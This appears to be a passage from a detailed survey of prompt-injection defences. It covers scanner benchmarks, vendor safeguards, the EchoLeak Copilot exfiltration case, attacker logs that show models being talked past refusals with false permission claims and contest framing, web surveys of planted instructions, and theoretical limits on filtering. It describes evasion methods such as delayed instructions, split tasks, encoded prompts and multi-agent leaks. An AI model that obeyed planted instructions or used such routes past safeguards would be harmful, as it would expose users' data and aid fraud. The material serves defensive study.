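In nine commercial products, mostly coding agents, delayed attacks succeeded in 43% to 83% of trials and immediate ones in at most 3%. Both kinds of attack had the same two turns of conversation, so the difference isn't merely due to the delayed ones having an extra turn. Each percentage comes from only 30 trials, so the true rate for the 43% result could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 61%.

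Meta SecAlign, the model trained to resist injections, blocked every immediate attack in this study but carried out 11.8% of the delayed ones, all at the second turn. By then the instruction was in the conversation history, and the newest message was a harmless one from the user. A scanner that checks only new messages would miss it for the same reason, so it has to catch the instruction when the document first arrives.

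### A test that measured length

To find out whether scanners could do that, the researchers generated 10,000 malicious instructions, each in an immediate and a delayed form. Their first version of the test was much too easy because it presented the malicious instructions alone, with a median length of about 20 words, while the harmless texts were about 120 words long. A classifier could get nearly everything right by learning that short texts were attacks, but it would then have failed on any real document.

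The corrected version puts each malicious instruction in the middle of a harmless document, so that scanners can no longer use length to tell which texts contain attacks. The researchers drew the harmless texts from eight sources, including emails, Wikipedia and chatbot conversations, and kept both forms of each attack together in either the training data or the test data. They tested PIGuard, Prompt Guard 2 and PIShield, which applies logistic regression to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B.

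The table gives results for delayed attacks, first with the scanners as released and then after retraining on such attacks. "Attacks that still succeed" refers to AgentDojo runs with Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, where 34.3% of attacks succeeded without a scanner. The researchers applied the scanners to recorded runs and aimed for a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Caught in documents, as released | Caught in documents, retrained | Attacks that still succeed, as released | Attacks that still succeed, retrained |
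|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 52.7% | 87.8% | 22.7% | 7.5% |
| PIGuard | 40.5% | 89.5% | 31.7% | 8.1% |
| PIShield | 13.4% | 99.2% | 9.7% | 29.2% |

As released, PIShield was the worst of the three scanners on documents and the best on agents' tool results. After retraining, it was the best on documents and the worst on tool results, but this comparison isn't fair because the researchers retrained it on texts cut to 256 tokens and then used it on texts of up to 4,096. In both cases, an operator who picked a scanner for an agent by its score on documents would have chosen badly.

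The paper attributes part of the attack's success to scanners that had never been exposed to delayed instructions. Its own figures only partly support this. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 47.1% of the delayed attacks and 24.0% of the immediate ones, while PIShield caught 77.9% of both. The delay clearly helped against the models, but it doesn't seem to have made the text harder to recognise for these two scanners, which were weak on both forms.

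PIShield's false alarms are another example of the context problem. At its default threshold, it flagged 97.6% of the harmless texts from one collection of instructions for chatbots but none of the harmless Wikipedia articles. It seems to have responded to any instruction, whether or not someone had planted it.

Retraining also made some scanners flag harmless text. After three rounds of training, Prompt Guard 2 flagged 47.2% of harmless Wikipedia texts and PIGuard flagged 39.2%, although neither had flagged any before. Prompt Guard 2 still flagged none after the first round, but its F1 was slightly lower then (0.934) than after the third (0.941), so a developer who kept the version with the best F1 would have kept the one with the false positives. PIShield, which retrains only 4,097 numbers and leaves the language model unchanged, flagged 0.3% of the same texts.

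### Setting the threshold for long documents

Szczepaniak and colleagues also built their own scanner, DeFuse, which scores overlapping windows of 15 words and gives the document the highest score. This keeps a short instruction from getting lost in a long text, but at a fixed threshold of 0.5, the false-positive rate rose steeply with the number of windows:

| Words in the document | Harmless documents flagged |
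|---|---|
| 20 | 6.4% |
| 100 | 30.6% |
| 500 | 85.6% |
| 2,000 | 100% |

The scanner still ranked documents well at every length, with an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.997. Only the threshold was wrong. To keep the false-positive rate for a whole document at a chosen level, the rate for each window has to be much lower:

rate per window = 1 − (1 − rate per document)^(1/N)

where N is the number of windows. For a 5% rate on a document with 402 windows, each window can have a false-positive rate of only about 0.013%. The formula assumes that windows make independent errors, which overlapping ones don't, so an operator would do better to set thresholds on harmless documents of the right length. When the researchers set one on emails for a 5% rate and applied it to full-length government reports, DeFuse flagged 83.9% of them.

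The threshold mattered just as much on agents' tool results. DeFuse let 25.8% of delayed attacks succeed at a false-positive rate of 0.10%, and 3.0% at a rate of 5%. The paper's abstract gives the 3.0% figure, but a scanner that flags one in twenty harmless tool results would interrupt many ordinary tasks.

### Attackers who know the defence

Szczepaniak and colleagues didn't test DeFuse against an attacker who rewords the condition to avoid it, which they name as its main open weakness. They cite a 2025 paper by Zhan and colleagues, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, as evidence that attackers who adapt can defeat other defences for agents. Nasr and colleagues later reached the same conclusion for four scanners.

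Adapting attacks to a defence is also becoming easier to automate. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, AI coding assistants read the code of three defences, including DataSentinel and MELON, worked out their hidden prompts and assumptions, and wrote attacks tailored to them. The attacks were in ordinary language and raised success rates by up to 50–60%.

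## Reports from systems in use

Experiments show what attackers could do, but researchers need evidence from real products to learn what attackers actually do and how well scanners work against them. The companies that run those products publish only some of this evidence. The rest comes from security researchers who disclose particular failures, from attackers' own prompts, and from searches of the web for planted instructions.

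### Where developers put their scanners

Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI combine scanners or other safeguards with a model trained to resist injection, or with fixed limits on what the model can do.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files, has a classifier for indirect injections, which Microsoft calls cross-prompt injection attempts. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists other Microsoft defences, including the Prompt Shields scanner and spotlighting, which separates untrusted text from the rest of the prompt. Microsoft also developed FIDES, which uses fixed rules to control where information can flow, so it can stop an attack without recognising it.

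Google protects Gemini in Gmail, Docs and its other Workspace products with trained classifiers, prompted language models and fixed rules. The rules can require the user to confirm an action, clean up web addresses, or restrict which tools the assistant may use in sequence. Google can block a newly discovered attack with a pattern rule while it retrains the slower classifiers, according to *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026). Google generates variants of each new attack, trains on some and tests on others. It also runs simulated attacks with and without each defence. Gavish reports that attacks now succeed less often but gives no rates.

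Anthropic's probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them. In some products, users can also turn on auto mode, which adds a classifier meant to block dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both checks. *AI Firewalls Are a Layer Not a Wall* (nate, 2026), a blog post for a vendor of competing controls, quotes Anthropic's finding that auto mode in its coding agent let through about 17% of "overeager actions", which were not necessarily caused by injections.

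OpenAI updated Atlas, its browser agent, in December 2025 after its own testers found a new class of injection. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reports that the update combined a model trained on attacks with stronger safeguards around it.

### Anthropic's results with and without safeguards

In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a document that describes a model's abilities and risks, Anthropic compares injection attacks with safeguards on and off. The coding and computer-use tests used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, with 200 attempts per scenario. In the browser test, Anthropic used attacks by professional testers, with 10 attempts per scenario. The safeguards were probes in the first two tests and auto mode in the third. These are the results with the models' extended reasoning switched on:

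| Test and model | Attempts that succeeded, safeguards off | Attempts that succeeded, safeguards on | Scenarios broken, off | Scenarios broken, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Coding, Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 8 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
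| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Browser, Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Browser, Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Browser, Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The probes' effect varies widely. In coding, they stopped 68% of the attacks that would have worked on Opus 5, close to the 70% given earlier for Opus 4.8, but only 9% for Mythos 5. In computer use, where the agent operates a graphical interface, they stopped 28% of the attacks on Opus 4.8. Some of this variation is chance, since attackers broke three more coding scenarios against Mythos 5 with the probes on than off, and the probes are unlikely to have helped them.

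In coding, changing the model lowered the attack success rate more than adding probes did. Without any scanner, the rate was 92% lower for Opus 5 than for Opus 4.8. But a model that resists attacks in one setting may not resist them in another. Mythos 5 was slightly more robust than Opus 5 in coding but far less robust in the browser.

Auto mode stopped nearly every attack in the browser test. The published comparison doesn't separate the probes from the action classifier, so it's unclear how much each contributed or whether they fail independently, as Anthropic intends. It also gives no false-positive rate, and the result would be less impressive if auto mode blocked many legitimate actions. By the earlier 3/n rule of thumb, breaking none of 129 scenarios is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios.

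The attackers may also not have fully adapted to the systems they attacked. In the coding test, Anthropic trained the attacker on earlier models and used it on newer ones. For the browser test, Anthropic doesn't state whether the testers wrote their attacks with auto mode on. In previous system cards, Anthropic had used a live contest against its latest model, but it was still setting one up for Opus 5.

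In an older computer-use test of Opus 4.6, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with the weaker safeguards of the time, according to VentureBeat. These percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, so the difference is probably only three scenarios.

### OpenAI's results

OpenAI trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to find prompt injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in an August 2026 update. Indirect attacks in OpenAI's tests succeeded 3.77% of the time.

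Anthropic's system card includes the three GPT-5.6 models in a comparison on a Gray Swan benchmark, and the two companies' results put these models in opposite orders:

| Model | OpenAI's indirect tests, average success rate | Gray Swan benchmark, success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The tests use different attacks and allow different numbers of attempts, so both sets of figures could be accurate. But a customer choosing between Sol and Luna would reach opposite conclusions from the two sets. Each company also chose which tests to publish, and Opus 5 came first in the comparison Anthropic published.

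Companies can also choose easier attacks for their tests. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes GPT-6 Astra, the successor to the GPT-5.6 models, as "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT‑5.6 Sol".

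### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is a well-documented failure of an injection scanner in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Aim Labs discovered it in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Aim Labs is part of Aim Security, which sells security tools for AI products (Dark Reading, *Researchers Detail Zero-Click Copilot Exploit 'EchoLeak'*, 2025).

An attacker could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out confidential information just by emailing instructions to an employee. Copilot could follow those instructions if it later retrieved the email while answering a question. United Nations University's *The Silent Threat Lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot* lists emails, OneDrive files, SharePoint documents and Teams conversations as the data Copilot could draw on.

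In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral describe how several controls failed one after another. A malicious email got past the injection classifier, a filter for outside links missed some of them, and an automatically loaded image could send data out through a Microsoft service that the page's security rules allowed.

Only the classifier depended on the meaning of the email. The other controls dealt with links and web addresses, which a program can check against fixed rules. Blocking the data at any of those controls would have stopped this attack even though the classifier had missed it. Willison (2025) had already seen similar attacks on a dozen other products. In his view, the danger arises whenever a system combines private data, hostile text and a way to send data out. Removing any of the three protects the data even if the attack goes undetected.

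According to *EchoLeak* (2025), initial repairs had begun by April 2025, and Microsoft finished the fix on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure on 11 June. Microsoft's advisory calls the flaw "AI command injection". TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and that customers didn't need to do anything to get the fix. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, though the company could only know about attacks that left traces it recognised.

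EchoLeak shows that Microsoft's classifier could miss an attack with serious consequences, but does not report how often it misses attacks. Laboratory tests of Azure Prompt Shield measured miss rates on different attacks, without Copilot's other defences.

While Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, was investigating a breach in July 2026, its main cloud-based language model refused to analyse forensic data, which delayed the response. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* attributes the refusal to the model's built-in guardrails. If so, this was a false positive, but the account doesn't establish whether a separate scanner or the model's own training caused it.

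### Attackers' own prompts

In August 2026, Cisco's security research group Talos published an analysis of prompt logs from people who had used coding assistants and chatbots for hacking and fraud. The attackers had exposed the logs online by accident, according to the Axios article *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). The logs came from computers running tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini.

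In Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, the researchers report that they found no sophisticated encoding or similar tricks. Most of the time, an attacker simply claimed to have permission and the model complied. The analysis describes several approaches:

| Approach | Why it can work | Possible countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to own the target or have permission to test it | The text alone can't prove or disprove the claim | Require proof from outside the conversation |
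| Presenting the task as a hacking contest or paid bug hunt | Legitimate researchers make the same requests | Check the target against the contest's or programme's published scope |
| Splitting a job across sessions, files or agents | Each part looks harmless alone | Monitor the account's actions together |
| Storing a claim of permission in the assistant's memory | The claim affects every later session | Treat saved instructions as unverified |
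| Using neutral verbs for hostile actions | The usual warning words are missing | Judge the actions as well as the wording |

One attacker wanted to email millions of people under the name of an old social network. The model first described the plan as "phishing-adjacent", but reversed its assessment after the attacker claimed that the recipients had been members of the network, although the names of the datasets suggested otherwise. Character normalization and decoding would not have helped, because the false claim was in plain English.

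The Hephaestus operation used more than a dozen specialised agents and 15 written procedures, so no single agent had the whole objective. Talos found little or no evidence that the models objected. A scanner that checks one request at a time would have the same difficulty as one that reads a long document in segments, because neither checks the whole at once.

The models sometimes refused or challenged requests. One repeatedly challenged a man building tools to flood websites with traffic, but it had already written the basic software. Others refused to test companies' systems without evidence of permission. After one refusal, an attacker switched to a model without safety training, which did the work.

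Google Cloud reports that a group it calls UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor. SecuriTricks' *How attackers are jailbreaking LLMs with CTF framing* (2026) describes several independent operators who presented attacks on five applications as hacking contests or security research. The models copied this framing into the code they wrote, including into passwords and session names, so defenders could search for it in their own logs without access to the attackers' prompts.

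The Talos logs come from people careless enough to expose them, and more careful attackers may use more elaborate methods. Talos says the pattern occurred "most of the time" but gives no success rate per attempt. The logs also don't show whether a refusal came from a scanner or from the model itself, so they can't be used to measure how well either works.

### Planted instructions on the web

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They grouped similar matches together and checked them manually, confirming 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages in a million. They found more through two other search services, bringing the total to 15,387.

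The search is a real-world case of the base rate problem. The phrases matched 20,350 pages in Common Crawl, of which 10,674 did not contain a real injection. That is a false-positive rate of about 0.0009%, far lower than that of any scanner in the earlier tests, but precision was still only 48%. A scanner with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 1.2 million of the same pages. Even if it caught every injection, fewer than 1% of the pages it flagged would contain one.

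Most of the injections were crude and repetitive. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of them, and the most common one told the reader's AI system to return random numbers. Few seemed intended to rob anyone:

| Apparent aim | Injections (some have several aims) |
|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted content | 4,093 |
| Expose AI bots | 3,096 |
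| Override instructions for an unclear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as comments and the headers that a server sends with the page. Others used tiny or low-contrast text. Both methods hide an instruction from people without changing its characters, so a scanner that receives the same source as the model can still read it. A scanner that receives only the visible text would miss it.

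The injections rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. The highest rate at which models followed the injections was 8%, for smaller models given plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure. A model that only summarises a page can do little harm, so these rates don't measure the risk to an agent with access to email or payments.

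Google published a survey of Common Crawl in April 2026. It searched for known phrases, had Gemini classify the matches, and then had people review the results. Most of the raw matches were harmless, often articles about injection, the same kind of text that scanners wrongly flag in laboratory tests. Among the real injections, Google found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and attempts to keep AI agents away, but only a few aimed at stealing data or deleting files. It saw little sign of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

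Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Without the underlying counts, we can't tell whether the rise was from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, a separate survey by the security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several sites, which Forcepoint thinks suggests organised tools. Neither survey found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

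### How much disguised text matters

The logs and surveys suggest that an operator should test a scanner on plain attacks before testing it on rare encodings. These tests should include false claims of permission, tasks split into harmless parts and instructions that look like ordinary business text. Character normalization is worth having because it takes little compute, but a scanner that resists every known way of disguising text could still let through the requests in the Talos logs.

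The two web surveys give only limited evidence that disguises are rare, because both started by searching for known phrases and so would mostly miss injections that were encoded or carefully reworded. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the injections in their survey were direct attempts to override the model's task, but this partly reflects their search phrases, many of which were direct overrides.

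The Talos logs contain more evidence about jailbreaks than about injections. An attacker who plants instructions in an email has more reason to disguise them than someone who asks a model for harmful code, because the email has to get past whatever scanner the victim uses. Someone who wants harmful code can switch to a model with fewer restrictions, as one attacker did. Attackers in both groups may also use plain text only because it still works, so disguises could become more common if scanners got better at catching it.

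An operator's own records have a similar blind spot. If the operator knew the detection rate on real attacks, it could estimate how many its scanner had missed:

missed attacks = confirmed alarms × (1 − detection rate) / detection rate

A scanner that raised 900 confirmed alarms would have missed 100 attacks if its detection rate was 90%, and 2,100 if it was 30%. The log would look the same in both cases, and a detection rate measured on a test set may not hold for real traffic.

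Reviewing a random sample of passed texts would give direct evidence, but it takes a lot of work when attacks are rare. In the earlier example with 1,000 attacks in a million requests, a scanner that catches 90% of attacks passes roughly 990,000 texts, 100 of which are attacks. A reviewer would have to read about 9,900 passed texts, on average, to find one attack. Planting test attacks in the live system takes less work and measures detection under real conditions, but only for attacks the operator has thought of.

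## Theoretical limits on filtering text

Testing can't prove that a scanner catches every attack, because someone may later write a new one that gets through. Several researchers have tried to prove that no scanner can catch them all. Their proofs depend on assumptions, some of which fit real products better than others.

### Undecidable meanings

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) distinguish syntactic rules, which concern the characters in a text, from semantic rules, which concern what the text means or does. A program can always enforce a ban on certain words, which is a syntactic rule, but Glukhov and colleagues argue that any program will make mistakes enforcing a ban on malware, which is a semantic rule.

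The argument uses Rice's theorem, which applies to computer programs, including those that language models write. By this theorem, any question about what a program will ever do is undecidable, unless the answer is the same for all programs. A question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

The proof starts from the halting problem. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a perfect malware scanner. They could take any program A and write a second program that runs A in isolation and deletes the user's files if A ever stops. The second program is harmful exactly when A stops, so the scanner's verdict would solve the halting problem. A perfect malware scanner therefore can't exist. A narrower question, such as whether a program deletes a file within its first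 million steps, is decidable, because a scanner can run the program for that many steps and check.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, because computers have limited memory and models write answers of limited length. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model could output any finite text, an error-free scanner would exist only for decidable policies. For any other policy, every scanner would misclassify infinitely many texts. They also show that with a fixed limit on length, an error-free scanner always exists, because a finite list of the forbidden texts would suffice. But for an undecidable policy, no general method can produce that list for every limit.

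A scanner can make infinitely many mistakes and still be wrong on only a negligible share of traffic. Amer and colleagues prove that for any mix of traffic and any target error rate above zero, some scanner blocks all forbidden text and wrongly blocks harmless text less often than the target. It passes a long list of common harmless texts and blocks everything else. Nobody could compile such a list for a chatbot, but the proof shows that undecidability alone doesn't imply any particular error rate.

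### Coded answers and harmless parts

Glukhov and colleagues have another argument that does apply to texts of limited length. Suppose a user can ask the model to write its answer in a code that only the user can read. If a forbidden answer is still forbidden in code, the scanner would have to block everything or nothing, because any text could be the coded form of a forbidden answer.

Glukhov and colleagues note that this conclusion doesn't cover methods that read the answer together with the request, which may contain the instructions for encoding the answer. The argument also leaves out how likely a text is to hide a message. A soup recipe could in principle be a coded message, but almost none are, and an operator can accept the small risk of letting one through.

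Splitting a task is harder to defend against. A function that encrypts files, for example, is part of both ransomware and backup software. A user could request such parts in separate conversations and combine them, which Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt. A scanner that judges one answer at a time can classify every part correctly and still miss the harmful task they add up to. Similarly, scanners missed attacks that Zhou and colleagues had scattered across the segments of a document.

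At the extreme, a model that could only answer yes or no might still reveal a forbidden text one bit at a time. A text of 1,000 characters at 8 bits each would take 8,000 requests, so an operator could stop this by limiting requests or monitoring accounts. Mosaic prompts also require a user who knows how the parts fit together, so a model that supplies single letters helps only someone who already knows the text.

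Glukhov and colleagues accept that detection can make attacks harder. They recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and monitoring of users, instead of expecting a better classifier to solve it.

### A filter weaker than the model

The arguments about undecidability ignore how long a scanner takes. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study scanners with limited computing time, which they call filters. Their main theorem is about filters that read prompts:

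| Part of the theorem | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Honest users | They write many different harmless prompts, and the filter must pass nearly all of them. |
| Attacker | The attacker can write prompts about as quickly as honest users. |
| Filter | It runs much faster than the model and can't inspect the model's internals, though its developers can try prompts on the model beforehand. |
| Cryptographic assumption | Time-lock puzzles exist. These let someone lock a message quickly in a way that takes others a set amount of computation to open. |
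| Conclusion | For some models, an attacker can write prompts that cause harmful output and that no such filter can tell from honest ones. |

The proof assumes that a locked message can look like random data to anyone without the time to open it. Honest prompts also involve random choices, since people can word a request in many ways. The attacker hides the locked message in those choices, so the prompt looks like a harmless request. The model has time to find the message and open it, but the filter doesn't. If a fast filter could recognise the attacker's prompts, it could also tell locked messages from random data, which contradicts the assumption.

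For example, if a message takes ten seconds of computation to open, a scanner that has to answer within 100 milliseconds can't open it in time. Extra processors don't help, because each step of the computation depends on the one before. Stacking several fast scanners doesn't help either, because together they still have too little time to open the message, though stacking can lower the miss rate on a fixed set of attacks.

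### Does the theorem apply to real models?

The theorem proves that some models can't be protected this way, but it doesn't show that any current model is among them. The model in the proof checks every prompt for a hidden message and carries out whatever it finds. Ball and colleagues concede that this behaviour may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones. They cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, in which thieves used a seemingly artificial flaw to steal more than $60 million. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show how likely such an attack is against an ordinary chatbot.

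The title of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore overstates the theorem. The article also describes a simpler attack that needs no specially built model. Researchers led by Jaiden Fairoze encoded forbidden requests, and chatbots including Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok decoded and answered them. Quanta Magazine attributes this to the chatbots' filters, but Ball and colleagues describe the safeguards that failed as part of the models, so the attack is weak evidence about separate scanners.

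In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), a later version of their paper, Ball and colleagues tested two small scanners on 1,097 jailbreaks, first in plain text and then in five simple encodings:

| Jailbreak prompts missed | Llama Guard 2, 8 billion | ShieldGemma, 2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 34.4% | 79.5% |
| Encoded, range over five encodings | 66.2% to 88.1% | 78.4% to 92.0% |

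Encoding the prompts at least roughly doubled Llama Guard's miss rate, while ShieldGemma missed most of them with or without encoding. These results show that, in practice, a weaker scanner can miss encoded text that the model it protects can decode. They don't test the theorem, which concerns hidden messages that show no sign of being encoded. An operator could decode the simple encodings used here before scanning, or block text that looks encoded.

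### Stronger scanners and scanners that read the answer

A scanner with as much computing time as the model could open the locked message too, so the main theorem wouldn't apply to it. Ball and colleagues consider such a scanner unrealistic because it would be too expensive to run, and ask why anyone who had one would still use the untrusted model. They also prove versions of the theorem that hold against much stronger scanners, but these assume the model has a secret key that helps the attacker, which in practice would mean that someone had put a backdoor in the model.

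They conclude that developers must invest at least as much in safety as in capability. The theorem doesn't support such a broad claim, because it covers only filters that can't inspect the model's internals. A probe like Anthropic's reads the model's activations, so it can use computation the model has already done. Nothing guarantees that a probe will catch every attack, but the theorem doesn't rule out one that does.

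A scanner that reads the answer also doesn't have to decode a hidden request, because the model has already done so. In Ball and colleagues' tests with plain-text jailbreaks, Llama Guard flagged 33% to 41% of the answers to prompts it had missed, and ShieldGemma flagged 10% to 17%.

Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem about the limits of filters that read answers. It holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model, but it assumes that judging the harm takes more computation than the filter can do. Their example of such harm is a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. They acknowledge that filtering answers is trivial if harm is easy to recognise. Plain instructions for making a weapon are probably closer to the easy case, because a user has to be able to read them too.

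Other impossibility proofs don't apply to ordinary scanners. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) shows that a defence can't make every output safe if it rewrites similar prompts in similar ways and leaves safe prompts unchanged, but a scanner that blocks text doesn't rewrite prompts.

### When an incomplete scanner is worth having

None of these theorems gives an error rate for real traffic, and a low error rate on ordinary traffic wouldn't settle the matter either, because attackers choose their own texts. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower limit on the expected loss:

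expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

where α is the share of uses by attackers, σ is the chance that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the scanner, and λ is the smallest loss this causes. Suppose attackers account for 0.1% of uses, succeed half the time and cause a loss of exactly $1,000 each time. The expected loss is then $0.50 per use, or $500,000 over a million uses. A scanner that lowered the success rate to 5% would reduce this to $50,000, even though attacks remained possible.

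Making attacks take more effort can also lead some attackers to give up, which lowers α. For example, the scanners that Nasr and colleagues tested made successful searches against Gemini take longer. The extra attempts might deter someone who has to send a separate email for each one, but not someone who can automate the search. When a single success could expose a whole customer database, the remaining risk may be too high however much effort an attack takes.

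### Limiting actions instead of judging text

Amer and colleagues also explain why controlling actions can work where judging text can't. A program can block every email to an address outside the company without determining why the agent tried to send it, provided the program can detect and stop each attempt. But enforcing a rule that no email may mislead its reader again requires judging what the text means.

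Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, also recommend controls outside the model. Their proof concerns how well anyone can tell trusted instructions from untrusted text once a model has converted both into the same kind of internal representation. If the two sources are equally common, the standard formula for the lowest possible error rate is:

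lowest error rate = ½ × (1 − D)

where D, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text look exactly alike and 1 if they never overlap. With D at 0.9, even the best classifier would be wrong 5% of the time. Nobody knows D for real traffic, but it's unlikely to be 1, since a sentence such as "Convert all prices to euros" could come from either source.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps the two sources apart. It develops Willison's earlier idea of using one model to plan and another to read untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose an employee asks the shop's assistant to summarise a supplier's note and email the summary to a colleague, Ana.

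1. A privileged model reads the employee's request but never the note. It writes a short program that fetches the note, requests a summary and emails the summary to Ana.
2. A quarantined model reads the note and writes the summary. It has no access to tools.
3. Other software runs the program, keeps track of which values came from untrusted text, and checks security rules before each use of a tool.

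If the note contains an instruction to send the customer list to a stranger, it may mislead the quarantined model, but that model can't add a step to the program. CaMeL therefore doesn't need to detect the instruction. However, the note could still make the quarantined model write a false summary.

### What CaMeL costs

The separation also blocks some legitimate work. If the employee tells the assistant to follow the instructions in the supplier's note, the privileged model can't plan the task because it never reads the note. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo. The drop in completed tasks can be much larger with some models. In *AutoDojo* (2026), an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash and facing no attacks completed 63.2% of tasks without a defence and 28.1% with CaMeL. CaMeL also reduced the attack success rate from 50.4%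 to 0.3% in one test and from 34.7% to 0.3% in another.

CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that with GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as it did without a defence. Better models may reduce the loss of usefulness, since the privileged model has to write a correct program without seeing the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their extension of CaMeL interfered less with the work of more capable models.

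Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, point out that CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so it doesn't protect a user who is tricked into pasting a malicious prompt. Information can also leak indirectly. If a secret number sets how many times a program repeats a web request, anyone who can count the requests learns the number.

CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each of three agents its own CaMeL protection and planted an instruction in a database. One agent retrieved the text, and a coordinating agent included a summary of it in a request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted and emailed private data to the attacker. The researchers' extension to CaMeL fixes this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. On their benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded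 without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the extension.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) argues that no fixed policy on an agent's actions can stop every attack based on false context without also blocking some legitimate actions. In the earlier example of the altered invoice, a rule that blocked the fraudulent payment would also block payments to honest suppliers. The argument applies only if the agent can't check whether an invoice is real. The shop could avoid the problem by comparing the account number with one the supplier had confirmed by phone.
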